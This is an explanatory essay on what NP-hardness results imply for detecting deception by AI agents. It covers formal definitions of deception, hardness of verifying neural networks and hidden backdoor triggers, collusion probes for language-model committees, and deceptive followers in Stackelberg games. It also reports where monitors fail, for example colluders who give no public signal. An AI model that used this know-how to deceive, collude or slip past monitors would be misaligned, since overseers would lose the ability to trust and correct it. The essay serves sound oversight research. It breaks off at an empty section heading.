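# What the NP-hardness of detecting deception does and does not imply for AI oversight

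## What it means to call deception detection NP-hard

Several papers prove that some version of detecting deception by an AI agent, or of checking that an agent never misbehaves, is NP-hard. The term comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the size of the input. Roughly, a problem is NP-hard if nobody has a method for it that is both fast and right on every input, and most computer scientists expect that no such method exists. An overseer is the person, program or institution that must decide whether an AI agent is deceiving, and a detector is a method for making that decision. How far an NP-hardness theorem rules out a good detector depends on what exactly "problem", "hard" and "deception" mean in the theorem.

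### Problems, instances and certificates

A decision problem is a general question with a yes-or-no answer, and an instance is one concrete input to it. In the travelling salesman problem, the question is whether a round trip through a list of places can stay within a distance limit. One instance is a list of 24,978 places in Sweden with a limit of 855,597 units. Complexity theorists classify a problem by how quickly the best method's running time on the hardest instances grows as the input gets longer. A method runs in polynomial time if this worst-case time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and P is the class of decision problems that have such a method. On an input of length 100, a method that takes cubic time needs about a million steps, while one whose work doubles with every extra unit of length needs about 10^30.

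The Swedish instance is real, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* uses its history to explain another class, NP. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets someone check the answer quickly. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of exactly 855,597 units, which anyone with the map could confirm by adding up the distances. That tour is the certificate when the budget is 855,597 units. With a budget one unit smaller the answer is no, and there is no such obvious evidence for it, because it is a claim about every possible tour. The proof that no shorter tour existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer. Problems whose no-answers have short, quickly checked proofs form the class coNP. "Is every tour longer than the budget?" is in coNP, because a single tour within the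 budget proves the answer is no.

Most hardness proofs start from a problem called 3-SAT. Its instances are logical formulas whose variables can be true or false, arranged in clauses of three parts each, and the question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. Take this formula with three variables and four clauses:

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (x or not y or not z) and (not x or y or not z)

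Each clause fails under exactly one of the eight possible assignments.

| x | y | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | clause 1 fails |
| false | false | true | all clauses true |
| false | true | false | all clauses true |
| false | true | true | clause 3 fails |
| true | false | false | all clauses true |
| true | false | true | clause 4 fails |
| true | true | false | clause 2 fails |
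| true | true | true | all clauses true |

The answer is yes, and any one of the four remaining rows is a certificate. Four more clauses can each rule out one of those rows. The first, (x or y or not z), fails only when x and y are false and z is true. With all four added, every row fails and the answer becomes no, but a proof of this has to account for all eight rows.

With n variables there are 2^n rows, and the obvious algorithm tries them all, but faster ones exist. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) recounts how algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, so 3-SAT does not need fully exponential time. The new running times still grow faster than any polynomial. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

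Hardness passes from 3-SAT to other problems by reduction. A reduction efficiently translates instances of one problem into instances of another while keeping the answer the same. If 3-SAT reduces to a new problem, then a fast method for the new problem would also solve 3-SAT fast, because one could translate the formula and run the method on the result. Richard Karp recalls in *P Versus NP* that the technique grew out of Stephen Cook's 1971 paper on satisfiability, and that his own 1972 paper opened the way to proving thousands of practical problems equivalent in this sense. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete and reductions can be chained, a single reduction from 3-SAT proves that a new problem is NP-hard.

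Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP*, gives an example in which firms that fix prices together want to know whether a partner has cheated. An instance consists of a market, the agreed pricing strategy, and the prices and sales that the firms observed. The question is whether some state of demand could explain those observations if every firm kept to the agreement. Maymin translates a 3-SAT formula into a market by creating one firm per clause and treating each assignment as a possible state of demand, in which a firm sells one extra unit exactly when its clause is true. Suppose that every firm charged the agreed price and, apart from a little noise, sold the extra unit. Some state of demand explains this if and only if some assignment makes every clause true, so a fast method for detecting cheating would also solve 3-SAT quickly. When no assignment satisfies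 the formula, the instance contains sales figures that this market could never produce. This is strange as economics, but the proof is still valid because a reduction only needs instances that someone can write down.

### What counts as deception

A theorem about deception also needs a definition precise enough to compute with. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, took one from philosophy and adapted it to agents in a game. To deceive, on this account, is to intentionally cause another agent to act on a false belief that one does not hold oneself. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition when these conditions hold together:

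1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe it.

Belief and intention are hard to apply to software, so Ward and colleagues define both by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. An agent intends to influence something if it made its choice in order to have that influence, meaning it would have chosen something else if the effect had already been in place.

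The main example is a signalling game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, then T sees that choice and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In one equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S scores 2 by defending, because it avoids an attack, but would score only 1 by honestly retreating. When T sees S defend, it knows that nine out of ten defenders are strong, so it does better not to attack.

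When S is weak, this equilibrium is deceptive. T acts as though S were strong and would have attacked had it known S was weak, so T has a false belief. S intends to make T hold off, since a weak S would retreat and collect 3 points if T were going to hold off anyway. The remaining condition is that S does not believe it is strong. This holds on the behavioural test because S defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not respond to the proposition "S is strong". By the same test, a strong S does not believe that it is strong either, so the technical sense of "believe" differs from the everyday one. A strong S is still not deceptive, because T's belief is then true.

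The conditions leave out honest mistakes. A tennis umpire who sincerely calls a ball in when it was out misleads the player without deceiving anyone, and so does a submarine that sends the correct position of a minefield over a noisy channel that garbles it. Deception also differs from lying. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews the philosophical criteria using the example of an estate agent showing a flat. An agent who lies about the quality of the parquet to a customer who is a skilled carpenter deceives nobody, since deception has to succeed. But if the agent truthfully remarks that the parquet shines, so that the customer will conclude it is of high quality, the agent may deceive without saying anything false. A detector that only looks for false statements would therefore miss some deception and flag some failed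 attempts at it.

The definition is also hard to apply because two of its conditions are counterfactual. They concern what T would have done with better information and what S would have done had T's response been fixed in advance. Someone who knows the whole game, including its payoffs and policies, can work these out, but this is often impossible from a log of what happened. Ward and colleagues concede that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour.

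### Three tasks for a detector

People use "detecting deception" for at least three tasks: judging whether one recorded run contains deception, deciding whether an agent would deceive on any possible input, and finding which members of a group are colluding. The detector has different information in each task, and a hardness theorem for one does not necessarily apply to the others.

A detector judging one recorded run gets a transcript, which may include the instructions, messages, tool calls and written reasoning of a single episode. Black-box monitors, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes them, read only the text a model produces, while white-box methods inspect its activations, the internal numerical states from which the text comes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports mixed results from direct comparisons of the two. The usual problem with this task is missing information. In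 the signalling game, a log that reads "S defended, T did not attack" is the same whether S was strong or weak, and no amount of computation can recover S's type if the log omits it. Evidence from language models fits this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study of seven kinds of lie in which every detector failed most where the transcript alone could not show the lie. NP-hardness is not relevant in such cases, because it concerns the work needed to reach an answer that the input already determines.

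A detector that decides whether an agent would deceive on any possible input takes the agent's policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) wrote such a detector for small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. Its inputs are the game, both agents' policies, an alternative policy for comparison and the proposition at issue. It goes through the settings, the possible combinations of chance outcomes, and tests the conditions for deception in each. It returns "deceptive" at the first setting that meets them all, and "not deceptive" only after checking every setting. The method is exact, and it is instant on the paper's two games because the signalling game has two settings and the other has six. If the signalling game had 30 independent yes-or-no facts instead of one, it would have more than a billion settings.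 Sahbane and colleagues warn that the exhaustive check might become intractable in realistic problems.

An overseer may have a language model's policy in the form of its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, or may only be able to run the model. An agent that deceives on exactly one of 2^n inputs will pass almost any test suite, and a tester who can only run it can do no better than keep trying inputs. This is true regardless of any theorem about NP. A detector with the weights could in principle reason about the mechanism instead of searching, and the hardness theorems matter in this case because they apply even to a detector with the full description of the agent. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study the related question of whether an agent will ever run a dangerous program. They find that the problem is undecidable for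 agents with unbounded resources and, for bounded agents, complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains both NP and coNP.

Franco and Gershenson also prove that individually safe agents can be unsafe as a group, so certifying every member does not rule out collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) defines collusion as coordination that requires direct or indirect communication and leaves agents outside the group worse off. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) set up the detection task as a committee of language-model agents that debates for four rounds, then votes between a fair option and one that a hidden subset wants to push through. The monitor has access to each agent's public messages and activations, but not to the agents' instructions, the colluders' private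 channel, or the number of colluders. A perfect detector has to give the right verdict on every possible subgroup. If at least one agent colludes and at least one is honest, a committee of eight has 254 possible subsets of colluders, and a group of 40 has about a trillion.

A large number of subsets does not by itself make a problem hard, though. Mohsin and Rahman score each agent separately and combine the scores with scan statistics, a family of techniques for finding an unusual subset without trying every one. Their monitor identified the right suspects before the vote, and they found that it did so mostly by detecting in the activations which agents had been instructed to collude. Monitors that read only the public messages again lacked information. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, and the best monitor they could build using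 public positions caught 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Proving that an agent deceives, and that it never does

Deciding whether an agent deceives on some input, like deciding satisfiability, means determining whether something exists that passes a test. The certificate is an input on which the agent deceives, and anyone can verify it by running the agent on that input and checking the conditions for deception. In the signalling game, the certificate is the single word "weak", and checking it takes a few comparisons of payoffs.

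This works under two assumptions. First, the run must be short. If an agent first deceives only after an exponentially long run, it leaves nothing that anyone can check quickly. Very long runs by bounded agents also raise the complexity of Franco and Gershenson's problem to PSPACE. Second, checking a single input must be quick. It is quick for a small game with known payoffs, but people disagree about how to identify a language model's beliefs and intentions, so they may dispute even an example that looks clear.

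"This agent never deceives" is the negation of that statement, so it makes a claim about every input. A single counterexample refutes it, which under the same assumptions puts it in coNP. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that verifying the broader property of perfect safety is coNP-complete. A proof that an agent never deceives has to rule out deception on all 2^n inputs, just as the proof that the eight-clause formula is unsatisfiable has to rule out every row. Nobody knows a general way to do this with a short proof. If every true instance of a coNP-complete problem had a short proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

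Particular agents can still have short proofs of honesty. If the whole program of S is "defend when strong, retreat when weak", and T responds sensibly, a short argument shows that T never ends up with a false belief. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a different kind of limit. It proves that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant system of sufficiently high complexity, and therefore argues for requiring a specific certificate with each system.

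A fast, always correct method for answering "does it ever deceive?" would answer "does it never deceive?" just as fast, by swapping yes and no. A theorem that the first question is NP-hard is therefore the same obstacle to building a detector as a theorem that the second is coNP-hard. For an overseer with limited time, however, it is much harder to show that an agent never deceives than to show that it sometimes does. One example can establish that a developer shipped a deceptive agent, while a developer's promise that an agent never deceives also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

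All these theorems concern methods that must be right on every instance. Maymin notes that NP-hardness guarantees that hard instances exist, but concluding that the instances people actually meet are hard takes a separate and stronger assumption about average-case hardness. The size of the instance matters too. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis are faster in the limit, but Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's bound as first proved beats the best older algorithms on general 3-SAT only beyond about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. Majdoddin's own improvements to the algorithm lower the estimate to about 2^(8.6 billion), a number with more than two billion digits. A statement about how difficulty grows can therefore be true without making a difference to any formula that anyone will ever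 write down. An overseer has to judge a particular model, running with particular tools on a finite set of tasks, and a theorem about all possible agents does not by itself show that this is hard.

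## Theorems that put the hard problem on the overseer

A hardness proof constructs particular instances, and the theorem's implications for an overseer depend largely on what those instances look like. In the construction that is easiest to follow, an agent lies exactly when a logical formula is true.

### An agent that lies when a formula is true

In a variant of the signalling game from the previous section, S also observes n bits that T cannot see, and the game includes a fixed 3-SAT formula over these bits. The payoffs stay the same, except that a weak S now loses 3 points if it defends when the bits make the formula false.

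S's best policy is to defend whenever it is strong, and to defend when weak only if the bits make the formula true. If they do, a weak S scores 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. If they make it false, a weak S scores −1 by defending. T should still attack only if S retreats, because at least nine out of ten defenders are strong. This is T's best response for every formula, so T never has to work out whether the formula can be true.

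When the bits make the formula true, the payoffs and both players' choices are the same as in the original game, so a weak S that defends deceives T for the same reasons. In every other setting, T's belief about S's strength is correct. S therefore deceives T in some setting if and only if some assignment of the bits makes the formula true.

The four-clause formula from the previous section has three bits, which together with S's strength give 16 settings. S deceives T in exactly four of them, those where S is weak and the bits satisfy the formula. Adding just the other four clauses to the game's description makes S honest in all 16 settings.

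Each instance of this problem describes the game and S's policy, and instances grow with the number of hidden bits. The question is whether S deceives T about its strength in any setting. The reduction from 3-SAT is efficient because it only copies the formula into the game, so the problem is NP-hard. It is also in NP, because a deceptive setting is a certificate that can be checked quickly. The problem is therefore NP-complete, and asking whether S never deceives is coNP-complete. For an agent with 100 hidden bits, the exhaustive detector of Sahbane and colleagues would have to check up to 2^101 settings.

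S is a simple agent. It evaluates one formula and makes one choice, and a detector that sees the bits and S's strength can judge any single run immediately. An overseer who reads S's program could also refuse every agent that has a branch for defending when weak. This rule is instant and catches every deceiver of this kind, but it also rejects honest agents whose formula can never be true. The theorem shows that, unless P = NP, no fast method can catch every such deceiver without also rejecting some honest agents.

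### The same question for neural networks

An overseer can't simply read a branch off a neural network's weights, so we have to ask the question again for networks. Guy Katz and colleagues answered it in the 2017 paper that introduced the verification program Reluplex, by proving that checking even simple properties of networks built from ReLU units is NP-complete. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

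*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, a short online note, gives a reduction from 3-SAT that one can check by hand. It uses a network with a single hidden layer and asks whether any input can push the output up to a threshold. The inputs are real numbers, so the network first has to reward inputs that behave like true-or-false values. For each input x, four ReLU units compute

relu(x) + relu(−x) − 2 relu(x − 1) − 2 relu(−x − 1)

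This expression equals the absolute value of x between −1 and 1 and decreases outside that range, so its maximum is 1, reached only when x is 1 (true) or −1 (false). For each clause, the network subtracts the value of one more unit. For (x or y or z), that unit is relu(−x − y − z − 2), which is 1 when all three inputs are −1 and 0 for the other seven combinations of 1 and −1. With n variables, the output can reach n only if every input is 1 or −1 and no clause fails.

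The four-clause formula becomes a network with 16 hidden units whose output reaches 3 on exactly four inputs. The eight-clause formula needs 20 hidden units, and its network's output never exceeds 2. If an output of 3 triggers a lie, the first network lies on those four inputs and the second never lies.

Real-valued inputs also make it less obvious that a yes-answer has a short certificate. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives the standard argument that one exists. Once someone specifies which ReLU units are active, the network is linear, so linear programming can quickly find a suitable input or show that none exists for that pattern. The number of patterns can double with each added unit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) accordingly ties the worst-case cost to the number of non-linear units, and notes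 that verifiers still struggle beyond a few million neurons.

The network in the reduction gets wider as the formula grows, but verification is also hard for narrow networks, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. An instance of their problem consists of a ReLU network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four units per layer, a region of allowed inputs, and a region of outputs to look for. Deciding whether any allowed input leads to an output in the second region is NP-complete. In this problem, the network grows in depth rather than width.

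Because the network has only four inputs, the exponentially many cases must be encoded in the digits of those inputs. The proof starts from Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, and encodes the contents of a machine's memory in the inputs as base-4 digits, using only 1 and 3. The network carries out the computation step by step. One of the four numbers it passes along is a flag that becomes positive, and stays positive, once the network reads an invalid digit. Without this flag, an input that does not encode any memory contents could produce a false yes-answer.

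Bournez and colleagues also feed the network's output back in as its next input, which is closer to an agent that acts repeatedly. If the maximum number of rounds is written in unary, with one mark per round, the problem stays NP-complete. If it is written in binary, a short instance can specify exponentially many rounds, and the problem becomes complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. With no maximum, the problem is undecidable. A width of six is enough for NP-completeness with smooth units such as tanh and GELU, even with a small numerical tolerance.

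Some questions about a single pass through a network are harder still. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model has a hidden trigger, a pattern that forces a chosen output whatever the rest of the input is. A candidate trigger is not a certificate the overseer can check quickly, since confirming that it always works means considering every input. Wurm proved that when the trigger's values come from a finite list, the problem is complete for Σ2P, a class one level above NP that covers questions of the form "is there a p that works for every x?" Most complexity theorists expect the two levels to differ. If they do, even an overseer who could get instant answers to ordinary robustness questions could not efficiently decide from them whether a trigger exists.

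Language models are transformers, which are more complicated than the networks in these proofs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof by Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin that verifying even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Moving from the simpler networks to transformers therefore gives no reason to expect an easier worst case.

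### Safety and alignment as properties to verify

Yao's theorem that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete concerns harm in general, not only deception. A harm function assigns a nonnegative number to each output of a policy, and the policy is perfectly safe if the harm is zero on every input. The formula-guarded agent shows why this is hard to verify. If its output is harmful exactly when its input bits satisfy the formula, the agent is perfectly safe exactly when no input satisfies the formula. The size of the problem is measured by the number of input bits and the length of the policy's description.

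Yao's argument assumes high expressiveness, meaning that the architecture can produce any pattern of yes-or-no outputs on any set of m inputs, where m grows as systems become more capable. It also assumes that safety requires a worst-case guarantee, so an agent counts as safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any possible input.

The hardness proof needs only a network that can evaluate a 3-SAT formula, which is less than the expressiveness assumption provides. The one-layer network above does this with four hidden units per variable and one per clause. Expressiveness on m inputs also does not by itself make verification hard, because if a policy is a table with m rows, an overseer can check it in m steps. The difficulty appears when a short description fixes the behaviour on exponentially many inputs. Even then, an architecture's ability to represent a hard instance does not mean that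 training produced one.

Yao also claims that the result still holds when some error is tolerable, but uses the symbol ε for two different things. In the definition of ε-robust safety, no input or perturbation of an input within distance ε may lead to a catastrophic output. This is at least as strict as perfect safety, so unsurprisingly it is just as hard to verify. In the definition of alignment error, ε is the share of inputs on which the policy does harm, which an overseer can estimate by sampling. About 3 billion random tests without a harmful output would give 95% confidence that the share is below one in a billion, the level Yao derives as a requirement. This is a lot of tests, but the number depends only on the tolerance and not on how many inputs exist.

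Sampling gives no such assurance if someone picks the inputs to cause harm or if the agent behaves differently during tests. Yao argues separately that worst cases become typical as systems grow more capable, but the coNP-completeness theorem does not establish this.

Ayushi Agarwal's *No certificate for alignment* (2026) covers alignment properties in general. According to Großmann, Agarwal proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a feed-forward network, in which information passes through the layers once, satisfies a non-trivial alignment property over its full input domain. The problem is undecidable for architectures that can run arbitrary programs. Agarwal also shows that finitely many observations cannot in general certify such a property when the range of possible inputs is open-ended.

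A property is non-trivial if some systems have it and others do not. Non-triviality alone does not make verification hard for feed-forward networks. "The network answers no to this one question" is a non-trivial property, and an overseer can check it by running the network once. The difficulty therefore comes from having to verify a property "over its full input domain". For arbitrary programs, even the property about one question is undecidable, because there is no general way to determine in advance whether a program will run forever. Großmann notes that all these results are worst-case and do not make every restricted system or every alignment property hard to verify.

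*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) has a similar theme to Agarwal's paper and relies mainly on undecidability. One of its starting points is Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. The paper extends this to systems that rewrite themselves, and proves that no algorithm can always tell from a system's current safety certificate whether the system will still be safe after its next modification.

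Other researchers have proposed avoiding undecidability by building only finite systems that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is then decidable for any one fixed system, though PSPACE-hard in the worst case, but objects that the guarantee does not extend to later versions of the system. This objection is strongest against a system that changes itself while nobody is checking. If an overseer examines every new version before it runs, each check is a decidable problem, though it may take a great deal of computation.

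### Coalitions of language-model agents

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, claims that it is NP-hard to detect collusion by coalitions of three or more language-model agents. In Guo's setting, each agent uses a language model to score the coalitions it could belong to. The overseer observes how the agents end up dividing into groups and must identify the coalitions that are manipulating the outcome.

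The theorem depends on a quantity called the Strategic Manipulation Dimension. For each possible coalition there is a rule that looks at the observed grouping and answers whether that coalition is manipulating. The dimension is the VC dimension of this set of rules, a standard measure from learning theory: the largest number of observations that the rules can label in every possible combination of yes and no. Guo's theorem has three parts:

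- The number of observations needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to the dimension.
- Detection is NP-hard for coalitions of size three or more.
- Detection takes polynomial time when the dimension grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of agents.

The thesis only briefly sketches the hardness part, equating the search for a manipulating coalition of three with the search for a satisfying assignment of a 3-SAT formula. This cannot be right as it stands, because there are too few coalitions. Among n agents there are n(n−1)(n−2)/6 coalitions of size three, which is 1,140 for 20 agents and 161,700 for 100. This number grows roughly as the cube of n, so a detector that can test each coalition in polynomial time can also test all of them in polynomial time.

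The sketch seems to confuse the three parts of each 3-SAT clause with the choice of three agents. A 3-SAT formula can have any number of variables, and one with 100 variables has about 10^30 assignments. Representing each assignment by a different choice of three agents would require about 20 billion agents, and a reduction that creates that many agents from a 100-variable formula is not efficient.

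The theorem also contradicts itself. To label d observations in every possible way, a set of rules must contain at least 2^d rules. With one rule per coalition of three, there are fewer than n^3 rules for n agents, so the dimension is at most 3 log2 n. For 20 agents this bound is about 13, and the exact count of 1,140 rules lowers it to 10. Detecting coalitions of three is therefore always tractable according to the theorem. If it were also NP-hard, P would equal NP.

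The tractability part also has a gap. VC dimension measures how many patterns the rules can produce, not how long it takes to apply one. Guo's definition gives no procedure for deciding whether a particular coalition is manipulating, and that step determines the running time.

If there is a true hardness theorem close to Guo's claim, the difficulty must come from somewhere else, possibly from testing a single coalition. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) works out how much computation an exact test takes in elections, where a coalition manipulates by casting insincere ballots that leave none of its members worse off and at least one better off. The test tries every combination of the members' ballots, so the number of combinations is the number of possible ballots raised to the power of the coalition's size. If ballots are full rankings, three voters have about 1.7 million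 combinations with five candidates and about 5 × 10^19 with ten, because the number of possible rankings grows so quickly. Something similar could happen in Guo's setting if a test had to consult an agent's complete scores, because each agent in a group of 20 belongs to 524,288 possible coalitions.

The problem could also be hard if the coalition grows with the group. There are 184,756 possible coalitions of 10 among 20 agents, and about 138 billion coalitions of 20 among 40. These counts don't prove that the problem is hard, but they rule out the simple argument that it is easy because every coalition can be checked.

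Another possibility is that the overseer has to find many small coalitions at once. Given a list of suspicious triples of agents, it might have to decide whether some of them together include every agent exactly once. This problem, exact cover by 3-sets, is NP-complete, whereas the same problem for pairs can be solved in polynomial time. Guo poses a different question, but this one would explain why the difficulty starts at three.

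Guo also reports a practical detector, SMD-Detect, which reached 94.2% accuracy on a set of coalition games, compared with 67.4% for a majority vote among simpler detectors. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.89. The accuracy and kappa together imply that chance alone would have been right about half the time, as in a test with roughly equal numbers of manipulated and clean games. Manipulation may be much rarer in real use. If it occurred in one game in 100 and the detector made errors at the same rate on both kinds of game, only about one alarm in seven would be genuine.

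The thesis has not established that the problem is NP-hard, so the good result does not show that a heuristic works well on an NP-hard problem. The games may also have been small. Guo's experiments on how coalitions form used 4, 8 or 16 agents, and 16 agents can form only 560 different triples.

The thesis nevertheless draws practical advice from the theorem. Its running example is an AI compliance assistant that serves an institution, its regulator and its auditors. Guo concludes that collusion among all three falls in the NP-hard range, and that separation of duties has to prevent it because statistical detection will not work. But three parties can form only one coalition of three, so there is no large set of coalitions to search. Complexity theory therefore doesn't support the advice in this example, though separation of duties may still be good advice because collusion can leave no trace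 in the available data.

### Leaders facing a follower who fakes preferences

In all these problems, the overseer has to detect deception. Research on Stackelberg games instead addresses how to act when the other side may be deceiving and there is no way to tell. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, which may be random, and a follower observes it and chooses a reply. A leader who does not know the follower's preferences can try to learn them from its replies, so a follower may gain by consistently replying as though it had different preferences.

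Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give the example of a security agency that can patrol one of two conservation areas while a poacher picks one to attack. The agency gains 1 point for catching the poacher in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 if the poacher succeeds. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, depending on black-market prices. Type A gains 3 from a successful attack on area 1 and 1/3 from one on area 2. Type B gains 1 from a successful attack on either area. Both types lose 1 if caught.

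If the agency knew it faced type A, it would patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Type A would then expect to gain nothing in either area, and the agency would average half a point, given the convention that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, which here is to attack area 1. Against type B, the agency would split its patrols evenly and average 0. But if type A imitates type B, the agency splits its patrols evenly and type A averages a gain of 1 point. The agency cannot detect this by watching, because a type A that consistently imitates type B behaves exactly like a real type B.

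The agency can, however, remove the incentive to pretend. When the poacher behaves like type B, the agency patrols area 1 just over half the time, so that a real type B would attack area 2. This lowers the agency's average payoff against a real type B from 0 to about −0.005. A type A that keeps pretending must now attack area 2 as well, where it expects to lose a third of a point, so it does better by being honest. Averaged over both types, the agency's payoff rises from 0 to about 0.25.

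In the general problem, an instance consists of the leader's payoffs and a list of possible follower types with their payoffs and probabilities. The leader seeks the policy with the highest average payoff, where a policy assigns a strategy and an intended reply to each type the follower might claim to be. Without deception, the leader can solve this quickly by treating each type separately. With deception, Gan and colleagues prove that even finding an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard, by a reduction from the problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two connected. The result holds even with only three possible replies, as long as the number of types can grow. A simple algorithm guarantees 1/n of the best payoff when there are n types, or 1% for 100 types, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more unless P = NP.

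Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, study a different goal. They compare what the leader gets from each type with what it would have got if that type had been honest, and look for the policy whose worst such ratio is highest. Deciding whether a policy can reach a given ratio is NP-complete in general Stackelberg games, by a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of choosing a limited number of points in a graph so that every connection touches one of them. In security games, where the leader spreads guards over targets and the follower attacks one, the same question takes polynomial time. Across the two papers, the leader's problem switches between easy and hard several times:

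| Leader's problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| General game, highest average payoff | NP-hard even to approximate |
| The same, with a fixed number of follower types | Polynomial |
| The same with any number of types, if the leader may randomise among responses to each claimed type and must make honesty each type's best choice | Polynomial |
| The same with randomised responses, but without the honesty requirement | NP-hard even to approximate |
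| General game, highest worst-case ratio | NP-complete |
| Security game, highest worst-case ratio | Polynomial |

Security games are easier because the outcome at a target depends only on how well guarded that target is, and more protection always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, whatever the attacker's type. The algorithm can therefore go through the types one at a time, starting with those the defender does best against. For each type, it calculates how much protection every target needs to reach the required ratio and to keep the earlier types from imitating this one. It never has to revise an earlier choice, whereas in a general game a response that deters one type may attract another.

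Gan and colleagues computed a policy for 5,000 attacker types and 500 targets in about eight minutes on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. No attacker type can gain by imitating another under this policy, so the defender does not have to detect imitators.

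## Theorems that put the hard problem on the deceiver

A follower who wants to fake its preferences in a Stackelberg game must decide which preferences to fake. Much of the literature on the complexity of deception studies this choice and proves that finding the best deception is NP-hard. That does not imply that detection is hard, because a deception can be hard to devise and easy to spot, or the reverse.

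### Hiding true facts

*Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies an adversary who never states anything false. There are n yes-or-no facts, each true with a known probability. The adversary sees all of them and may hide up to k. An observer sees the rest and predicts outcomes that depend on the facts. The observer does not suspect an adversary, so it assumes the hidden facts are missing by chance and uses their known probabilities. The adversary wants the prediction to be as far as possible from the one the observer would make with all the facts.

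Half-truths of this kind can mislead as badly as lies. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, each faulty with probability 0.7%, and fails if any part is faulty. It almost certainly has faulty parts, typically about seven. If seven are faulty and the seller withholds the reports on them, the buyer sees 993 clean reports and believes with about 95% confidence that the machine is sound. Estornell and colleagues prove that, in networks built along these lines, the distortion approaches the largest possible as the number of facts grows. The seller only has to hide the bad reports, which takes no clever search. But this works only if the buyer doesn't ask why those seven reports are missing.

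The adversary's choice becomes hard when the outcome depends on the facts in a more complicated way. Take the four-clause formula from the first section and add the clause (not x or not y or not z). The five clauses together are true when exactly one of x, y and z is true. Now let x, y and z be facts that each had a 1 in 64 chance of being true, suppose all three are in fact true, and let the outcome occur if the formula is true. An observer who sees everything knows that it will not occur. The adversary has these options:

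| Facts hidden | What the observer infers | Belief that the outcome will occur |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three are true | 0% |
| Any one | At least two are true | 0% |
| Any two | The visible one is true, the others almost certainly false | 97% |
| All three | All three are probably false | 4.5% |

The observer treats visible facts as true and hidden facts as almost certainly false, so the deceiver chooses an assignment by choosing which facts to hide. Hiding x and y produces the assignment "false, false, true", which satisfies the formula.

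The general proof does the same with n variables, but gives each fact a much smaller probability, 1/2^(2n), and lets the adversary hide any number of facts. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the right choice of facts to hide raises the observer's belief almost to 1, but if none does, no choice raises it above 1/2^n. (The proof tests the all-true assignment separately, since it corresponds to hiding nothing.) This gap is so wide that even an algorithm guaranteed to achieve only 1/n^100 of the best distortion could tell the two cases apart for large n, and so solve satisfiability. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the best half-truth within any polynomial factor.

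The problem is easy again when the probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of the facts. Hiding a fact then shifts the prediction by the same amount whatever else is hidden, so the adversary can rank the facts by that shift and hide the top k. For more complex networks, Estornell and colleagues tried a greedy heuristic that repeatedly hides whichever fact adds most to the distortion. It worked very well on random networks, but they also constructed networks on which it achieves almost nothing.

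### Announcing one rule and following another

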